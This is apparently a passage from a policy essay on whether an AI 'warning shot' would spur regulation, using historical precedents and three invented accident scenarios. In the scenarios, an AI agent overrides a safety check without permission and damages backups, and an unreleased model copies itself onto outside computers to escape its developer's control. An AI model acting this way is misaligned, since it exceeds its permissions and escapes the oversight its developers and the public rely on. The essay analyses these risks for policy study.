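People inside the companies have made a similar prediction. Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, October 9, 2026) reported that executives were planning for the aftermath of a disaster. According to a reprint, Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), the event they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. The article does not give their number or explain how the reporter chose them. OpenAI told Axios that its exercises do not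 treat any scenario as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

We can learn more about the politics from the companies' preparations than from their dates. Executives thought regulation had no chance of passing, but they wanted to shape the laws Congress would consider after a first catastrophe, so they concentrated on educating its members. In Kingdon's terms, they were preparing proposals for a policy window. They correctly assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections, and they expected them to then move fast to shut AI down. They also expected Democrats to have trouble doing so, because many members of Congress do not understand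 the technology, the economy depends on AI investment, and anyone can already download capable models.

Companies can use each of those obstacles to argue for containment, and a company that has already explained them to legislators will have a head start. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* says the aim is to brief Congress before anger leads to a law. Legislators who understand AI would probably write better laws, but they would be learning about it from the companies they might need to restrain.

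ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“* concludes that AI companies fear public anger more than the harm itself, citing Sam Altman's remark to Politico that the world should accept that some bad things will happen for the sake of the technology. That conclusion goes too far, because a company can plan for a backlash and also try to prevent an accident. OpenAI had paused some of its training in the weeks before.

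Neither Hinton nor the insiders said how large a part AI must play in an event for their prediction to count as correct. This will matter because accounts of an attack change as people repeat them. The Axios article mentioned a hacker from China who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from South Korean bank customers. In Digital Trends' summary, this became "rogue AI agents" that had reportedly hit two banks. The week of outages in November did not settle whether the prediction had come true either. On November 20, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) still placed Hinton's disaster in the future.

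### The dispute over warning shots

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether a smaller disaster would help to prevent it. The case that it would is partly psychological. The online essay *Warning shots* argues that people tend not to act without a warning event. Its writer ignored the risks of an unhealthy habit until a routine blood test showed high fat levels, then changed almost at once. Chatham House similarly thinks that a significant disruption will probably be necessary to end the deadlock in global AI governance.

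But the blood test is a weak analogy for an AI accident. Nobody disputed its result or offered a rival explanation, and the patient could act on the result without persuading anyone else.

Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, rejects the idea of relying on an AI disaster to rally the public. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she calls it a fantasy of easy, free support. She thinks it is callous to hope for a disaster, and she doubts that one would persuade people who had no idea beforehand what it would mean.

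Elmore imagines an AI system that decides intensive-care patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. Reporters write about ageing hospital equipment. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the next such event worries them less because they have heard a similar story before.

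In her view, a warning shot works if it gives people information they already knew would confirm the danger, if they recognise it quickly, and if it points to a next step. ChatGPT met these conditions for her, and she left her job in another field to campaign. But she had spent years thinking about language and machines, and very few of the hundreds of millions of people who tried the same chatbot changed careers. Her example supports her point about preparation, but it also shows that her standard is hard to meet.

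The confusion over the outages of November 2026 was much as she had predicted, but the polls fit her account less well. Most voters already agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future, which is at least part of the outlook she thinks they need. They lacked both an event whose cause they could recognise quickly and a next step they agreed on.

California and New York passed laws on catastrophic AI risk without any disaster, so some rules can pass without visible harm. Those laws are modest, though, and it may still be true that only visible harm will produce strong ones.

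In replies to Elmore's essay, one reader suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead of disasters. The reader thought people who expect such windows should keep finished proposals in reserve, build relationships with officials early, and avoid statements that would reduce their influence now but seem reasonable once a window opens. Elmore agreed with all of this. She objected that a movement that has done no groundwork can't turn up after a big event and expect people to accept its interpretation. Another reader complained that she had attacked a weak version of the idea.

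*Preparing for a warning shot* goes further, arguing that AI systems are now fairly likely to show dangerous behaviour in public before a catastrophe, and that hardly anyone is planning how to respond, especially to an ambiguous event. The two camps are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Both want work to begin now, but Elmore would focus more on the public and her critics more on officials.

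The history of international agreements supports both kinds of preparation. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and the industry resisted controls for a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, although no identifiable person had died from the damage. By then the United Nations had a forum for the negotiations, and the leading manufacturer, DuPont, expected to profit from substitutes.

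Although COVID-19 killed millions of people, members of the World Health Organization took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States and have no power to enforce it.

Chatham House argues that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting reform under four conditions: the problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers alike, it falls in a field with trusted experts, and governments already have a way to coordinate. The 2008 financial crisis met all four. Banks failed in many countries at once, and finance ministries and central banks could work through the G20 group of large economies. They agreed on stricter capital rules and set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, governments argued about where the virus came from, and trust in experts became partisan.

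Chatham House bases its list of conditions on three main case studies, too few to show which matters most. The 2008 crisis was also unusual because governments were rescuing the banks and could demand something in return. No international body yet has the technical knowledge and diplomatic trust on AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had on nuclear power in 1986.

Some researchers prefer the broader idea of a "risk awareness moment", a point after which a relevant audience is so concerned about extreme AI risk that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident can cause one, but so can a film or a resignation, and it can happen among company leaders without reaching the public. This describes September 2026 quite well, when some senators and chief executives became more worried while the polls hardly moved. Such a moment might still lead to nothing, because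 people may decide that AI's benefits justify the risk, or rival countries may not trust each other. As with Kingdon's original focusing event, researchers can identify such a moment only by its effects, which weakens the concept.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out tests that come closer to Birkland's. They cover whether an event would be sudden and visible and whether people would attribute it to AI. They also cover two things his definition leaves out: whether the event would come early enough to matter, and whether it would turn people against further AI development, since a cyberattack might persuade them to buy more AI for defence. The paper concludes that there may never be an event that produces an adequate response. Its standard is strict because it counts only measures that restrain advanced AI, so an accident could lead to sensible rules for banks and still not meet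 it.

### Three hypothetical accidents

The accidents below are invented, and the estimates are judgments based on earlier cases. Both assume American politics as it stood in December 2026, with Democrats about to take control of Congress, a president opposed to new rules, and several bills waiting in committee.

In the payments failure, a company that settles card payments and bank transfers in several countries lets an AI agent maintain its software. The agent overrides a safety check without permission and damages the backups, and payments stop for a week. In the hospital attack, criminals remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model and use it to lock patient records in a dozen countries, and several patients die waiting for treatment. In the laboratory escape, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers outside its developer's control and runs for four days, harming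 nobody, before staff find and delete the copies.

| | Payments failure | Hospital attack | Laboratory escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of cause | Poor for days, fairly good within a month | Criminals named within months, AI's part perhaps never settled | Good for specialists, poor for the public |
| Mobilisation | Very broad | Broad, but divided over open models | Narrow, unless an insider speaks out |
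| Main containment argument | One company set up its agent badly | Criminals and old software were to blame | Nobody was hurt and staff stopped it |
| Venue | Financial regulators | Police and cybersecurity agencies | The company, then the White House |
| Time for news coverage to halve | One to two weeks after payments resume | Less than a week, with brief revivals | A few days, unless there was a cover-up |
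| Probable rules | Limits on agents in finance | Penalties and money for security | Incident reports, outside inspection and pauses |

### The payments failure

For the first few days, many people would suspect a coordinated attack, as nearly half of likely voters did after the November outages. The company would have records of what its agent did, so investigators could probably establish the basic sequence of events within a month. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration took eighteen days to present preliminary findings on its failed router.

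A clear cause and wide disruption would not be enough to produce a law. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The cause was public within hours. A House subcommittee held a hearing that September, but Congress passed no law in response.

A week without payments would be far worse, because people would have trouble buying food and employers could not pay wages. Disruption to daily life seems to matter more to the public than technical damage. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline with a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The criminals who attacked Colonial reached its billing systems and never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and Americans queued for petrol. The hackers in Ukraine cut power to about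 230,000 people for only a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember that attack.

Shops, trade unions, banks and consumer groups would demand action after a payments failure, and legislators of both parties would have angry constituents. The harm would also cross borders and affect rich countries in similar ways, as the 2008 crisis did. The company's defenders would blame bad management, saying the company gave one agent too much access. AI developers would probably add that restricting the whole industry would deepen the economic damage.

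New rules would come first from regulators who already have the power to impose them. Within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. Congress passed a wider reporting law for critical infrastructure in March 2022, ten months after the attack. Financial regulators could similarly require firms to have a person approve an AI agent's changes to important systems and to keep backups that no agent can reach.

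Work on a broader AI law would have to continue after the public lost interest. Coverage would stay high until payments resumed, as it did while oil flowed from the Deepwater Horizon well. If it then fell as fast as coverage of the Haiti earthquake did, a story that had filled half the news would fill about 2 percent six weeks later. Congress passed its main financial reform 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

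A bill already in committee would therefore have a large advantage. The Kill Switch Act would probably cover this accident, because the failure happened outside a test and the developer was selling the model. But thousands of other firms might depend on the same model, so an order to shut it down could spread the disruption. Experts have also questioned whether anyone could turn off every AI system in a crisis.

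Whether people connected the failure to catastrophic risk would depend largely on what the investigators emphasised. If they stressed that the agent had deliberately got round a restriction, advocates could easily link the failure to loss of control. If they stressed carelessly granted permissions, most people would remember it as a banking failure.

### The hospital attack

The closest precedent is WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Chatham House. British hospitals cancelled appointments, and the attack cost the National Health Service £92 million. WannaCry exploited a known software flaw, and a researcher halted it by registering an internet address that the program checked. The American government publicly blamed North Korea seven months after the attack.

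Investigators would find it even harder to establish what AI contributed than to identify the culprits. When people misuse a model that runs on a company's servers, the company can search its records, as Anthropic did in 2025, but nobody keeps such records for a model that criminals have downloaded. The speed of the attack might still provide some evidence. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how quickly the hackers rewrote their code was a sign that they were using AI.

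This would be what Deborah Stone calls a story of intent, and the public would be angry, but mostly at the criminals. Hospitals and bereaved families would want better protection. Some would also want to restrict downloadable models, and companies that sell access to closed models might agree, since restrictions would hurt their competitors. Universities, small firms and developers of open models would answer that the proposal was self-serving and that criminals already had copies of the models.

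A government can't recall an AI model that people have saved on their own computers. Legislators faced a similar problem in 1995, when a bomb made largely from ammonium nitrate fertiliser killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Congress passed an antiterrorism law a year later. But farmers needed the fertiliser, and Congress didn't provide for registering its buyers until 2007. The Department of Homeland Security never completed the rules. When a dangerous product is widespread and useful, legislators find it easier to punish the people who misuse it than to restrict the product.

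The most likely results are therefore tougher criminal sentences and more money for hospital security. If the model came from China, the government might also ban it from official devices, as several governments did with DeepSeek's app. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises after WannaCry, but governments agreed on very little internationally. Police and cybersecurity agencies would lead the response, and many officials would conclude that defenders needed better AI. Anthropic argued the same in its report on the espionage campaign, because the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence.

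Once hospitals recovered their records, public attention would probably halve in less than a week, as it did after several American disasters. Arrests and court cases would revive it briefly.

### The laboratory escape

An AI system escaping its developer's control would be the best evidence of loss of control, but also the easiest accident to ignore. ČT24 reports that Anthropic warned on October 12 that AI systems could be only months away from copying themselves unstoppably across the internet. Specialists would regard an actual escape as serious confirmation. But the system's developer would hold almost all the evidence and could say, accurately, that nobody was hurt and that its staff had dealt with the problem.

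The public reaction would depend heavily on when people learned of the accident. If they found out while copies of the AI were still running and nobody knew how many there were, public alarm might last for days, as it did at Three Mile Island. If the company announced the accident a month later, after deleting the copies, and released a technical report with the announcement, interest might halve within days. If the company kept quiet and the news leaked, there would be a second scandal, as there was over the missing footage at Cruise.

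Near misses that only specialists know about often have little effect. One at the Davis-Besse reactor changed little before the Three Mile Island accident. An AI company could similarly miss the importance of an AI's escape by treating it as an ordinary security bug.

Biology offers a more hopeful precedent. In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that dozens of its workers might have been exposed to live anthrax, and weeks later staff found forgotten vials of smallpox at a government site near Washington. Nobody fell ill, but that October the White House cited these incidents when it stopped paying for certain experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017. Scientists had been arguing about such experiments since 2011, so a proposal was ready when the incidents happened.

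The White House could act quickly in that case because it was paying for the research. It does not pay for most AI development, so it would need contracts or persuasion. President Trump had also rejected calls for a slowdown. Voluntary pauses and an industry inspection body like the one nuclear companies founded in 1979 seem more likely than an act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act would fit the accident well, since it covers a company's internal use of a model. But an escape without victims would probably not be enough to pass the Act, unless a respected insider turned the escape into a public controversy.

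### How the response could go wrong

Investigators and the public might blame one person. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She had been looking at her phone, so the charge was defensible, but federal investigators had also criticised Uber's safety management. If an AI agent caused a payments failure, the person blamed might be the engineer who gave it its permissions. Punishing that engineer would not stop other companies from giving their agents the same access.

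Governments could also rush to pass laws that address the wrong thing. The antiterrorism law that followed the Oklahoma City bombing restricted prisoners' ability to challenge their convictions in federal court, which many Republicans had wanted for years. In Britain, a series of dog attacks led to the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which Parliament passed about two months after the government promised action. The act banned four types of dog, but hospital admissions for dog bites rose over the following decades because most bites came from other dogs. An AI law could fail in the same way if it targeted models from one country, or above a certain size, when the danger came from what agents had permission to do.

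A law passed quickly after a disaster can still be a good one. The early-notification convention adopted soon after Chernobyl addressed what had gone wrong, largely because it had a narrow gap to fill. A hurried law on AI would be safer if it were similarly narrow, such as a duty to report when an agent leaves its test environment.

Fear of punishment may make companies more secretive, and secrecy can lead to deaths. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about the approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The government then set up a confidential system, run by NASA, that lets crews report mistakes with some protection from penalties.

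*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence, cites air-crash investigation as an example of learning from disaster. It contrasts this with AI systems, which behave in ways nobody predicted. The contrast is fair, since investigators can usually explain why an aircraft crashed. AI companies could still share reports of near misses before they fully understand them, as airlines now do. Keeping the reports confidential would encourage honesty, but legislators would also need enough public information to judge whether the companies were improving.

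People may also get used to AI accidents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that Ukraine captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines, which would once have seemed like science fiction, and that the press treats robotic assaults there as defence-industry news. It also describes a cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face attack, though investigators had not confirmed whether AI played a part.

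Repetition can also have the opposite effect, as Kingdon found with air crashes, and nobody can say with confidence which effect would be larger for AI. Incidents that visibly get worse are more likely to keep people alarmed. If the same kind of breach happens every month and does little damage, people will probably start to see it as a normal part of using computers, much as they already see stolen passwords.
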